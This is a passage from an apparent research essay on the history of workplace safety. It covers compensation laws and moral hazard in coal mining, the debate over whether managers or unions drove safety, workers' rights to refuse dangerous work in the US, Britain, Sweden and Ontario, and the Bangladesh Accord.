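David Buffum reanalyzed the same deaths in 1992, adding state data on how many workers belonged to unions or worked in large firms. He got Chelius's result with Chelius's method. With other methods, the reduction was smaller, and he could not rule out that compensation had no effect. He also examined states' own counts of industrial deaths, which rose after the laws passed, but states counted deaths in different ways and may have begun to record more of them.

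Buffum found clearer evidence on the railroads, where accident rates fell after a federal law limited employers' use of the fellow-servant and contributory-negligence defenses. Given these results, making employers pay for accidents probably prevented some machinery deaths, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Why coal mines were different

Fishback studied coal mining in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930. He found that death rates were about 28 percent higher under workers' compensation and about 20 percent higher under laws that limited the common-law defenses, after accounting for the states' mining regulations, the price of coal, the use of cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. Buffum compiled a slightly different set of coal data and found increases of 19 and 25 percent.

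Better reporting may explain part of the 28 percent increase. A family that could claim benefits had more reason to make sure officials recorded a death as a mining accident, and Fishback and Kantor do not dismiss the possibility. But federal agencies collected the coal figures specifically for mines, and a death underground was hard to hide. For reporting to explain the whole increase, the earlier counts would have had to miss more than a fifth of the deaths.

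Fishback and Kantor's main explanation is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks once they are insured against the consequences. Miners paid by the ton already had a reason to keep loading coal and put off setting roof props. A miner who did this and was hurt by a roof fall could expect little or no compensation under the old rules, but he would receive benefits under workers' compensation, so he had less to lose by waiting.

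Compensation could lead to more deaths even though a miner had to survive to collect the benefit. Only about one accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal, so a miner who delayed setting a prop was mostly risking a bruise or a broken leg. If many men took that risk slightly more often, some of them would die.

Mine owners also had a reason to prevent accidents, and some set up first-aid teams and safety training, which lowered their premiums. But they could not cheaply prevent roof falls. A mine foreman might spend a whole day walking to the workplaces of sixty men, and the roof could change as soon as he left. A factory foreman could see sixty men in about two hours, and a guard on a gear kept working when nobody was watching. For many mine owners, paying the benefits was cheaper than hiring enough foremen.

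In an earlier version of Fishback's study, coal deaths rose by 20 percent or more in states with the state insurance funds that unions had wanted. In states with only private insurance, the rise was smaller and could have been chance. State funds may have been worse at rewarding safe mines, although some inspected mines and charged the safer ones less.

Fishback and Kantor conclude that the extra deaths did not leave miners worse off, because the men had chosen to work faster for more money. Their conclusion assumes that the miners judged the danger accurately and really had a choice. Some of the miners Eastman met had trouble getting props, and a roof that fell on a careless miner could also kill his helper.

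Moral hazard fits Fishback's finding that requiring foremen to visit the men more often was one of the few state mining rules that reduced accidents. Making employers pay more for accidents worked best where they could prevent them by changing a machine. Where safety depended on what a miner did while working alone, somebody also had to supply the props, check the roof and pay him for the time it took to make it safe.

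## Did workers lead the push for safety, or did managers and engineers?

Managers and engineers designed most of the guards and safer methods that American factories adopted after about 1910, and some workers resisted these changes. But unions and middle-class reformers did much to bring about the laws that gave employers a reason to pay for safety.

### The case for management

In *How factories were made safe*, the writer Jason Crawford argues that the push for safety came from above rather than from workers, relying mainly on *Safety First*, Mark Aldrich's history of American work safety. Crawford reports that only eleven of the more than 50,000 strikes in the building and coal trades in the last two decades of the nineteenth century were directly about safety. Coal miners also struck at least six times against safety measures. Five of those strikes opposed a new safety lamp, and another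 demanded the right to smoke in the mine at lunch.

Workers often resisted guards and safety rules when companies introduced them. Aldrich quotes a recollection that old-timers disliked being told how to avoid injury because they thought "someone had to get hurt, occasionally." Some men also thought it unmanly to avoid risks. Crawford argues that workers resisted because most people find it hard to weigh a small daily nuisance, such as wearing goggles, against a rare disaster. He concludes that safety usually has to come from someone in authority who can see the accident figures for a whole company.

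Large companies led the push for safety. US Steel and DuPont were among those that started safety programs before the compensation laws, partly because big firms had more to lose from bad publicity and could afford engineers. Many other companies became interested once accidents cost them more, and Aldrich traces the modern concern with work safety to this rise in costs. A railroad worker's death, for example, had once cost the company perhaps $200, but cost $2,000 after a federal liability law of 1908. Crawford thinks state factory inspectors achieved little by comparison, since states typically had fewer than one inspector for every thousand shops.

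### What the safety departments did

Safety engineers enclosed moving parts and added interlocks, which stopped a machine from starting unless its guard was in place. They fitted reversing mechanisms so that workers could clear a jam without reaching in. They also redesigned power levers so that an accidental bump would turn a machine off instead of on. Ford's engineers shared blueprints for their improvements with toolmakers. As more buyers asked for safe machines, manufacturers began including guards as standard equipment. As a result, even a small shop with no safety department got guards when it bought a new machine.

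The departments also trained workers and kept accident records. At one steel company, workers in their first month had accidents at twelve times the rate of the whole workforce, which was a strong reason to train them. Companies put ordinary workers on the committees that investigated accidents so that other workers would trust the findings. They ran contests between teams for the lowest injury rate, although these also gave teams a reason to hide injuries. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they had learned.

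Electrification also helped, mostly independently of the safety departments. Once machines had their own electric motors, factories no longer needed the overhead shafts and belts that had killed so many mill workers. British inspectors had failed to get the high shafts fenced in the 1850s.

### How far injury rates fell

Crawford takes these figures from Aldrich's book:

| Industry or company | Fall in injury rate | Injuries per million hours at the start | Injuries per million hours at the end |
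|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 96% | 43.2 (1912) | 1.9 (1937) |
| Portland cement | 96% | 97.0 (1909) | 4.3 (1939) |
| Steel | 88% | 80.8 (1907) | 9.7 (1939) |
| Paper and pulp | 67% | 46.3 (1920) | 15.2 (1939) |

The employers who supplied many of these figures wanted to look safe, so they may have underreported injuries. But another set of Aldrich's figures includes deaths, which are harder to hide. Between 1910–13 and 1937–39, the steel industry's death rate fell by about 68 percent, nearly as much as its injury rate, which fell by about 73 percent. Most of the improvement in steel was therefore probably real.

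Compensation laws do not easily explain the start of the decline. Steel's injury rate was 80.8 in 1907 and averaged 44.1 in 1910–13, when few of these laws had been in force for long. The two figures may cover different plants, and 1907 was a boom year, when accidents usually rose. Even so, the early drop is consistent with an effect from the safety programs that large steel companies started before the laws required them to pay more for injuries.

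Aldrich estimates that safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7 percent a year from 1926 to 1945, or about 50 percent in total, after allowing for lower labor turnover and shorter hours. The estimate may overstate what the safety departments achieved if it also reflects other steady changes, such as electrification. The recorded manufacturing rate fell by only 23 percent over those years, from 24.2 to 18.6, because the wartime boom brought in many inexperienced workers.

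Safety improved less at small firms because they paid much the same insurance premium whatever their accident record. The injury rate in manufacturing was 14.9 in 1939 and 15.2 in 1970, with a dip in between. Although unions were much stronger in those decades than before the 1930s, neither they nor the safety departments produced a lasting fall in the rate.

### What strikers asked for

Crawford's figure of 50,000 strikes is too high. The US Commissioner of Labor (1907) counted 36,757 strikes in all industries between 1881 and 1905, about 12,900 of them in building and coal. The 50,000 is probably a count of workplaces, so that one strike against fifty building contractors is counted fifty times. Even with the smaller total, only about one strike in a thousand was directly about safety.

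The count leaves out strikes that lasted less than a day, such as when a crew walked out of a gassy mine and returned the next morning. It also classifies strikes by their stated demands. About 41 percent were wholly or partly for higher wages, 23 percent involved union recognition or union rules, and 10 percent were for shorter hours. Some of these strikes must have included complaints about danger. For example, New York's shirtwaist makers struck in 1909 mainly over pay, hours and recognition, but some reportedly wanted unlocked doors as well.

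But most strikes for shorter hours were probably not aimed at safety. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's history of early factory laws, one early argument of the American ten-hour movement was that workers needed time to become well-informed citizens, and health became its main argument only later.

A better reply to Crawford is that workers usually sought safety laws instead of striking over safety. John Mitchell, president of the United Mine Workers, wrote that the public had always supported workers on factory safety laws, but that unions had little public support for laws on wages and hours. It therefore made sense for unions to strike for the wages and hours that legislatures would not grant. British miners likewise won their first inspectors through petitions.

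### Who lobbied for the laws

The Department of Labor's history credits organized labor with "most of the political muscle" behind the state factory acts. In Connecticut, for example, the Knights of Labor, then a leading national labor organization, called for a factory inspection law in 1885. The state's commissioner of labor statistics thought inspection unnecessary, and manufacturers helped defeat the 1886 bills. Opponents argued that inspectors would reveal trade secrets and discourage employers' voluntary efforts. The law passed in 1887, mainly because the Knights supported it.

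The statistical evidence that unions led the push is weaker. Fishback found that states with stronger unions did not introduce factory inspectors sooner than other states, although states with more coal unions did adopt mining laws sooner. States with larger factories introduced inspectors sooner, perhaps because large firms wanted their smaller competitors to bear the same costs. His measures of union strength were crude, and one was just the number of local unions in 1880. But the lack of a link between unions and inspectors fits union leaders' distrust of government at the time.

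Crawford is largely right that the factory laws were weak. Ten years after Connecticut passed its law, the state had only one inspector. When the Triangle factory burned in 1911, New York City's building department had 47 inspectors for 50,000 buildings. Fishback reports that Chelius and Buffum both studied industrial deaths, and that neither found clearly fewer deaths in states that spent more on factory inspection.

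Unions had more effect on the laws that raised the cost of accidents. When a reader suggested that unions deserved credit for such laws, Crawford replied that many businesses had supported workers' compensation while many unions had initially opposed it. This is true, but the unions' earlier campaign against the common-law defenses had helped persuade employers to accept compensation. Samuel Gompers of the American Federation of Labor changed his mind about compensation after studying Germany's system. He said he was impressed by how it made businesses take an interest in safety.

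British figures also weaken the claim that safety had to wait for company programs. The death rate in British coal mines fell from 1.61 per thousand workers in 1890–94 to 1.28 in 1900–04, while the rate in American soft-coal mines rose from 2.52 to 3.53. Aldrich attributes much of the gap to mining methods, since the British supervised their men more closely and did less blasting. Those methods explain the lower British death rate better than they explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions. British miners had stronger laws and their own representatives at the pit, but American mines were also adding cutting machines and electricity, which brought new dangers.

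### Why workers resisted

Many of the rules that miners ignored would have taken extra work or cost them money. Illinois and West Virginia banned "shooting off the solid," or blasting coal without first cutting a slot beneath it. The slot made the blast safer, but cutting it without a machine meant lying on one side and hacking at the seam for several hours. Miners routinely broke the rule. West Virginia miners also opposed bills that would have limited how they mined.

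Boal (2018) used records from about 500 coal mines to estimate that working more safely would have cost miners about $400,000 for each life saved, in 1921 dollars. That was probably more than the miners would have been willing to pay. A mine whose men worked 10 percent slower had about 5 percent fewer deaths. For example, if 4,000 miners each earned $1,000 in a year and 20 of them died, slowing down by 10 percent would cost them $400,000 in total pay and save one life. Each man would give up $100 to lower his chance of dying that year from 5 in 1,000 to 4.75 in 1,000.

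The miners who kept up their pace were paid by the ton, so a safety rule could cut their pay. They were therefore not necessarily bad at thinking about risk, as Crawford suggests. The miners who struck against the new lamp may also have been protecting their pay, since many safety lamps gave less light than an open flame and slowed the work.

Some of the resistance had causes other than lost pay. Aldrich describes the new rules as a loss of workers' control over their own jobs. Men who took pride in facing danger would also have disliked goggles even if wearing them cost nothing. Another of Crawford's readers, a former part-owner of a chemistry laboratory, recalled that staff there objected to safety glasses and closed shoes even though they were under little pressure to hurry.

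### Extra pay for danger

Workers could also accept a danger and ask for higher pay. *"Square Deal" or Raw Deal?* (Fishback and Kantor, 1992) found that American employers from 1884 to 1903 only partly compensated workers for the risk of accidents and paid nothing extra for the risk of occupational illness.

A union could increase this extra pay. *Unions and compensating wage differentials for workplace accident risk* (Anderson, 2021) followed 838 railwaymen at three companies in England and Wales from 1902 to 1912. As more railwaymen joined the main railway union, the extra pay for jobs with a higher risk of death rose. Anderson found no such increase for nonfatal accidents, but the data on them were poor. The government changed its definition of an injury at the end of 1906, and the number of reported accidents rose by 33 percent the next year.

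Kim and Fishback (1993), in *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945*, found the opposite trend on American railroads, where extra pay for risk shrank as unions and the government became more involved in setting wages. Anderson suggests that a union might have this effect because standard pay scales can remove differences in pay that reflect differences in danger.

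Workers who asked for danger pay were not always giving up on safety. According to *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, Sidney and Beatrice Webb argued in 1897 that unions reduced accidents partly by making dangerous work more expensive. But danger pay gives an employer a reason to remove a danger only if the employer can then stop paying extra. If a railroad pays 500 brakemen an extra $20 a year each, safer brakes will save it that $10,000 a year only if it can cut their pay afterward. The prospect of a pay cut gives the brakemen a reason to oppose the brakes.

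Some union leaders also defended dangerous employers, as Tony Boyle of the United Mine Workers did after the Farmington explosion.

### Who created the pressure and who designed the fixes

Employers often left a danger in place when the remedy was simple. Crawford recounts a case from Eastman's study, that of a sixteen-year-old steelworker whom Eastman called Angelo Guira. He pulled a lever that dumped red-hot pipes from a trough onto a cooling bed. One day a second pipe arrived before he had cleared the first and drove the first through his body. The mill installed a guard plate only afterward. Wooden casing for shafts was cheap in the 1850s, and Janney patented his coupler twenty years before Congress required automatic couplers. In these cases employers lacked a strong enough reason to act, and workers, reformers and inspectors tried to give them one.

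Legislators, however, could not have designed most of what safety engineers built. Aldrich found that it was almost impossible to write laws that were specific enough to enforce but flexible enough to suit many industries, and that new technology soon made such laws obsolete. Engineers inside a company could study its accidents and change the machines one by one. Management therefore deserves most of the credit for the designs and training. Unions share the credit for the pressure for safety with reformers such as Eastman, who was neither a worker nor a manager.

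Crawford accepts part of this, ending his essay with an imaginary debate in which a defender of capitalism admits that reformers helped bring about the change in the law. But his conclusion that safety will "rarely if ever" come from below is too strong. His strike figures cover only two American trades before 1900. British miners petitioned for inspectors in 1846, and more than 40,000 West Virginia miners stopped work over black lung in 1969.

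## How did workers gain the right to inspect, to complain and to refuse dangerous work?

Most safety laws before 1960 gave workers no role. Legislatures told employers which machines to fence, and officials checked occasionally that they had done so. In the 1970s the United States, Britain, Sweden and the Canadian province of Ontario passed laws that let workers act themselves, by calling in an inspector, inspecting the plant or refusing a dangerous job.

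Some workers had gained such rights earlier. British coal miners could appoint their own inspectors from 1872. In 1790 the first US Congress let a ship's crew order the ship into the nearest port if the first mate and most of the seamen thought it unseaworthy. The historian MacLaury, in *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, calls the 1790 law ineffective.

### The campaign for the American act

By the 1960s American workers had varying state safety laws, many of them badly funded. States hesitated to pass strict laws because manufacturers could move to states with laxer ones. Unions were also increasingly worried about chemicals. A 1965 report by the US Public Health Service noted that a new chemical entered the workplace every 20 minutes and that evidence strongly linked cancer to work. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, urged President Lyndon Johnson to act on the report.

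Two government departments then argued over which would run a national program. In 1967 the public learned that almost a hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer, although federal officials had known since the 1940s that radiation in the mines was dangerously high. The Labor Department imposed a radiation limit on its own authority, and its version of the safety bill won Johnson's support.

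Johnson told Congress in 1968 that work killed more than 14,000 Americans a year and injured 2.2 million. Union leaders testified for his workplace safety bill, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, campaigned against it. The Labor Department hurt its own case by publishing a booklet of gory accident photographs, many of which turned out to be 20 to 30 years old. The bill never came to a vote.

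Unions kept pressing for federal safety laws. Tony Mazzocchi of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers held meetings around the country where members described the dust and fumes they breathed, while the United Steelworkers did much of the lobbying in Washington. According to *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States*, unions helped mobilize hundreds of thousands of workers behind the coal mine law of 1969 and the general safety law of 1970.

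Mazzocchi also looked for allies among environmentalists, because chemicals that poisoned workers in a plant could also poison the nearby town. MacLaury thinks the environmental movement made people more aware of dangers at work. The alliance lasted, and several large environmental groups supported Mazzocchi's union when it went on strike at Shell over health and safety in 1973.

President Nixon offered a weaker bill in 1969. It would have had a five-person board set and enforce standards, and would have penalized only employers who broke them willfully and flagrantly. Critics pointed out that an employer could ignore the standards until an inspector arrived. The Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, partly because it preferred a board to the Labor Department and partly because it had decided that some kind of law was inevitable.

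In the Senate, Republicans came within two votes of substituting Nixon's plan for the bill the unions wanted. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then proposed a compromise in which the secretary of labor would set and enforce the standards and a separate commission would hear employers' appeals. The House passed a bill closer to Nixon's, but the committee that reconciled the two versions adopted the Senate's almost unchanged. Its one important concession removed the secretary's power to close a plant in cases of imminent danger. Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act on December 29, 1970.

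The unions narrowly won the argument over who would run the program. They had refused to compromise and lost badly in the House, so they owed much of the result to Javits and to the liberal committee chairmen who chose the negotiators.

### What American workers could now do

The act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an inspectorate within the Labor Department. It also placed a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury. An employer could therefore break the law by ignoring an obvious danger even if no specific rule covered it. This partly solved the old problem of safety laws going out of date as machines changed.

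OSHA must inspect a workplace if a worker gives it reasonable grounds to think that a danger is imminent. A workers' representative may accompany the inspector, which makes it harder for a manager to steer the visit away from the worst machines. If the inspector finds an imminent danger, the secretary of labor can ask a federal court to stop the work. Workers can sue the secretary for wrongly refusing to do so.

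Employers may not punish workers for using these rights. But a worker who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to complain, and only the Labor Department can take the case to court under the act.

### Two men and a wire screen

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 did not mention a right to refuse dangerous work. The Labor Department added one by regulation, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

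The case came from a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance men climbed onto the screen's frames to clear it and sometimes had to step on the mesh. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. The company began replacing the mesh with heavier wire in 1973. On June 28, 1974, a man fell to his death through a section it had not yet replaced.

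Nine days later two maintenance men, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to their superintendent. He let them point out the dangerous areas, but they were not satisfied with the repairs. On July 9 they asked the plant's safety director for OSHA's telephone number. He gave it to them but said they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer called OSHA that day. The next night their foreman ordered them onto a section of the old screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

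Whirlpool argued that Congress had considered and rejected a right to walk off the job. An early House bill would have let workers avoid certain toxic substances without losing wages, which opponents called "strike with pay." The Court replied that this clause dealt with slower-acting dangers, because it gave the employer 60 days to correct the problem. It also thought Congress had objected mainly to the pay.

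The resulting right is narrow. The worker must reasonably believe that the job carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must have no time to get help from the employer or OSHA. An employer does not have to pay workers for work they refuse, as long as it treats them no worse than others in a similar position. A worker can lose the job if a court later decides that the refusal was unreasonable or in bad faith. Deemer and Cornwell waited more than five years for the ruling, and the Court did not decide whether Whirlpool owed them the six hours' pay.

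An older labor law also protects American workers who walk out together over working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not fire seven non-union machinists for leaving a freezing workshop together. Workers covered by a collective agreement often have less freedom to walk out, because the agreement may ban strikes while it lasts. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* explains that some agreements give members a broader right to refuse dangerous work, but that the union has to enforce it because OSHA cannot.

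### The inspectors behind the rights

The right to call an inspector is less useful when there are fewer inspectors. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, a fall of 13 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The AFL-CIO's 2026 report on workplace deaths gave a ratio of 5.0 inspectors per million workers, the lowest in at least 45 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. About twenty states run their own inspection programs for private employers, so the federal figure does not describe the whole country.

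Recent rule changes have favored workers in some cases and employers in others. A 2024 regulation confirmed that workers could choose someone from outside the company, such as a union official or a safety expert, to accompany the inspector. This mattered most in nonunion plants, where every employee might be afraid to do so. In July 2025, under a new administration, OSHA extended its largest fine reduction for small firms, 70 percent, to employers with up to 25 workers. It also proposed to limit employers' general duty in jobs whose danger is part of the performance, such as stunt work. AFL-CIO's *hold the line for safe jobs* (2026) reports that the administration twice proposed ending grants for safety training and that Congress refused.

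### Britain: representatives who inspect

Britain reached a similar point after the opposite complaint, that it had too much safety law. In 1970 the Labour government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review that law. In its 1972 report, the committee counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. It blamed accidents largely on apathy, and thought that so much detailed law encouraged people to see safety as the inspector's job. Robens wanted a shorter law under which managers and workers would deal with most dangers themselves, an approach he called self-regulation.

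The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 followed much of this advice. Employers had to protect their workers, and anyone else the work might harm, as far as was "reasonably practicable." Inspectors who saw a risk of serious injury could now stop the work at once by issuing a prohibition notice, while American inspectors still had to go through a court.

Unions wanted the workers' side of self-regulation to be a legal right, and the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations of 1977 made it one when they took effect in October 1978. A union that an employer recognized for bargaining could appoint safety representatives from among the workers. These representatives could inspect the workplace every three months, investigate accidents and complaints, see the employer's safety documents and talk privately with government inspectors. The employer had to pay them for time spent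 on these duties and on training. If two representatives asked for a joint safety committee, the employer had to set one up within three months.

British safety representatives drew their power from knowing the plant, having a right to information and being able to call an inspector. They could not order anyone to stop work, but like the miners' checkweighmen, they could raise complaints that other workers were afraid to make.

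### Does self-regulation need a union?

Robens had assumed that managers and workers wanted much the same thing, but critics doubted this from the start. The sociologists Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong studied accidents in one factory and argued in 1973 that the men had been hurt while trying to keep production going, under pressure that their foremen knew about. If they were right, telling workers and managers to care more would achieve little, and somebody had to be able to slow the line.

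*Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (Croucher, Houssart and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar divide among later writers on regulation. Some think many companies want to do the right thing and will respond to help and encouragement, so regulators should save harsh penalties for the few that do not. Others see companies as "amoral calculators" that obey when they expect to be caught and punished. Even Richard Locke, a leading supporter of the cooperative approach, accepts that it cannot replace government regulation or strong unions.

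Evidence from Britain offers some support to both sides. Union membership fell from about 13 million in 1979 to between six and seven million in the 2020s, leaving far fewer workplaces with anyone entitled to use the 1977 powers. Yet deaths at work also fell, from about 650 employees in 1974 to fewer than 150 workers a year in the mid-2020s. The decline of mining, shipbuilding and heavy industry explains some of the fall in deaths, and the totals don't show whether safety would have improved faster with stronger unions.

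Regulations made in 1996 require employers to consult workers who have no union representative, but employers can do this directly rather than through an elected representative. If the workers do elect one, that person has no legal right to carry out inspections. Self-regulation therefore depends much more on the employer's goodwill in nonunion workplaces.

### Sweden and Ontario: stopping the job

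Sweden went further by letting a safety representative stop work for everyone at risk. Nearly 5,000 iron miners in the far north had struck without their union's approval in the winter of 1969–70, and their complaints about working conditions put pressure on union leaders and the Social Democratic government. Since 1974, a representative who sees an immediate and serious danger to life or health must first raise it with the employer. If the employer does not fix it immediately, the representative can halt the job until a government inspector decides whether it is safe.

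The manager cannot overrule the representative before the inspector decides, and the employer cannot claim damages for lost production, even if the inspector later disagrees with the representative. Unions appoint most representatives and can send regional ones into many small workplaces that have none of their own.

Representatives seldom use this power. Sweden has about 100,000 of them, but at most a few hundred stops a year reach the authorities. This count leaves out problems that managers fixed because a representative was about to stop the work, and nobody knows how common those are. Still, the low number suggests that unions have not made wide use of safety stops as a substitute for strikes, which employers had obvious reason to fear.

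Ontario's law began with a strike by uranium miners. In April 1974, about 1,000 miners walked out of the Denison mine at Elliot Lake, again without their union's authorization. They had learned that provincial officials had presented findings on lung cancer among Elliot Lake's miners to a conference in France before telling the miners. The strikers wanted the information and some control over the dust and radiation.

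The government appointed a royal commission under James Ham, an engineer. It found about 80 lung cancer deaths among Ontario's uranium miners, compared with about 45 expected for men of their ages. Ham concluded that miners were expected to work safely but had little say in the conditions that made the work dangerous. He recommended joint committees and worker "auditors" who would check conditions underground. The opposition New Democratic Party, which had close ties to the Steelworkers, took up the miners' case and made strong gains in the 1975 election, leaving the Conservatives without a majority. The legislature gave workers a right to refuse dangerous work in 1976 and passed a full Occupational Health and Safety Act in 1978.

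Ontario's process for refusing dangerous work has two steps. A worker who has reason to believe that a job is dangerous reports it, and the employer must investigate with the worker and a workers' representative present. The worker is still paid during this step. If the worker and employer still disagree and the worker has reasonable grounds for refusing, a government inspector decides. The employer may give the job to somebody else while waiting for the decision, but must tell that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Police officers, firefighters and many health workers cannot refuse work because of a danger that is a normal part of their job.

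This right is much easier to use than the American one, because the danger does not have to be imminent or threaten death. Even so, inspectors deal with perhaps a few hundred refusals a year in a province with several million workers. In 1990 Ontario gave trained members of joint committees the power to stop work, but in most workplaces a worker member and a management member must agree to use it. This requirement protects employers against misuse, but it also weakens the power when the two sides disagree, which is when a worker would most need it.

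### Bangladesh: a contract with the customers

On April 23, 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed. The factories' managers ordered their workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. The workers had good reason to refuse to go in, but they had no union to support them and many could not afford to lose their wages.

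Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, responded that May by signing a contract with clothing brands that bought from the factories, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The Accord covered about 1,800 factories and two million workers, roughly half of the country's garment workforce. A factory owner who might ignore a local inspector or a small local union would not ignore the company that bought most of the factory's shirts.

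Croucher and colleagues report that the brands had to make their suppliers accept independent inspections, carry out the repairs and let the Accord publish the inspection reports. If a factory refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to pay prices that let suppliers afford the repairs and, with some exceptions, keep their orders at about the same level for two years. Otherwise, a factory could spend heavily on fire doors and then lose orders to a cheaper factory that had not installed them. Workers got a complaints system, safety committees and the right to refuse unsafe work, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*.

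The Accord had about $11 million a year and 94 engineers, or about 47 engineers per million workers. That is more than nine times OSHA's ratio of inspectors to workers in 2026, although the Accord covered only one industry. Companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance, in the same year as the Accord but without unions. It let brands choose the inspectors for their own suppliers.

The unions could also take a brand to arbitration. A dispute went first to a seven-member steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award, according to the clause quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*.

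IndustriALL and UNI brought two such cases in 2016, against brands whose names remain confidential. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear them, and both brands settled within about four months, before the main hearing. IndustriALL says one brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The repair money came to at most about $13,000 per factory, which would not pay for strengthening many buildings. But the cases showed other brands that the unions were willing to enforce the contract.

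Croucher and colleagues consider this legal force the main reason the Accord worked better than earlier voluntary codes. They also credit the alliance behind it, because the global unions could bring a case and campaign groups could threaten a brand's reputation with shoppers. They are less impressed by the changes inside the factories. Repairs often missed their deadlines, unions and brands disagreed about how much the brands were paying, and workers' representation remained weak and often dependent on the employer. They doubt the improvements will last unless that changes.

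### The repair record

In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions, took over the inspections. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that the council could not legally force brands to leave a factory that failed to make repairs. But the brands still have a binding contract with the global unions. Its current version, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, took effect on November 1, 2023, according to International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

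By June 30, 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards in the 1,773 factories then covered and had confirmed that 81 percent of the hazards were fixed, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). They had not confirmed repairs for nearly 30,000 hazards, including about 19,000 that factories had not reported fixing.

Progress was also slower than the average on some expensive and important items. Inspectors had confirmed little more than half of the repairs to fire alarms and sprinkler systems. The program began checking boilers later, and inspectors had confirmed only 13 percent of those repairs, although factories reported 73 percent done. The council had found critical defects in 641 boilers, and about half of these were shut down temporarily or permanently.

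Workers have used the complaints system more than 4,000 times, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* and its accompanying updates. Many complaints concerned sick leave, maternity benefits, forced overtime or harassment, and remedies included reinstating dismissed workers. A plan to accept complaints about wages and other matters was on hold in February 2026. There is no comparable count of how often workers refuse to enter an unsafe building. If a factory closes for safety reasons, the brands are supposed to ensure that workers keep their regular income, which American law did not guarantee to Deemer and Cornwell.

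Whether the Accord covers a factory depends on which brands buy from it. In October 2025, a fire killed at least 16 people at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka, where the exits were locked. As far as the Accord's staff knew, no brand in the agreement bought from the factory.

At the end of September 2026, the agreement covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The International Accord reported that the wider framework agreement, which also includes Pakistan, had 300 brands that month and renews automatically for a second three-year term. The Bangladesh program runs only to December 31, 2026. In April, with hundreds of factories still unfinished, the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate an extension.

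## Do unions and safety committees reduce deaths and injuries?

Although unions do many things that should make work safer, most studies comparing union and nonunion workplaces found either no difference in injuries or more injuries in the union workplaces. Newer research explains much of this puzzle. After 1993, union coal mines in the United States had far fewer deaths than similar nonunion mines, and a randomized experiment in Bangladesh found that active safety committees made garment factories slightly safer. Outside mining, there is good evidence that unions bring in more government inspectors, but there is not yet good evidence that they lower the average injury rate.

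### Why union workplaces looked more dangerous

By the 1980s the United Mine Workers had safety staff in Washington, regional representatives who dealt with the federal mine inspectorate, and a safety committee at each mine. The committees trained members, inspected the mine and accompanied government inspectors. Under the union's main collective agreement, they could shut down a dangerous section of the mine in extreme cases.

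Even so, Morantz (2013) reports in *Coal Mine Safety* that two studies of American coal mines in the mid-1970s found more disabling injuries in union mines. Appleton and Baker studied 213 mines in eastern Kentucky and western Virginia in 1978 and found that union mines had more injuries in total and more serious ones. They suggested that lower motivation among union miners or the union's system of bidding for jobs might be to blame. Studies of construction, manufacturing, forest-product mills and public employees also mostly failed to find that unions reduced deaths or injuries.

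Reporting bias is part of the explanation, since union members have less reason to fear being fired for reporting an injury. Some unions may also encourage members to exaggerate. Two studies found that among workers who described similar rates of injury, union members were more likely to receive workers' compensation. In 1982 the US National Research Council reported that the extra injuries in union mines disappeared when its researchers counted only the types of injury that mines were more likely to report.

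Dangerous workplaces also give workers a reason to form a union. Suppose a gassy mine has ten serious injuries a year and a safer mine nearby has six. The men in the gassy mine form a union, which reduces the number to eight. Anyone comparing the two mines afterward would find a third more injuries in the union mine, although the union had prevented two a year.

In *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (2017), Li, Rohlin and Singleton followed American manufacturing plants before and after their workers voted on whether to unionize. Government inspections became more frequent before the vote, almost entirely because employees complained more. Recorded accident rates were fairly stable over the same period, so the workers were probably reacting to dangers that had existed for some time.

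The bias could also make unions look more effective than they are. Mine owners who spend the least on safety might be the best at defeating unions, so the mines that unionized would have been safer anyway. Morantz thought this plausible but knew of no study that had confirmed it.

### Coal mines before 1930

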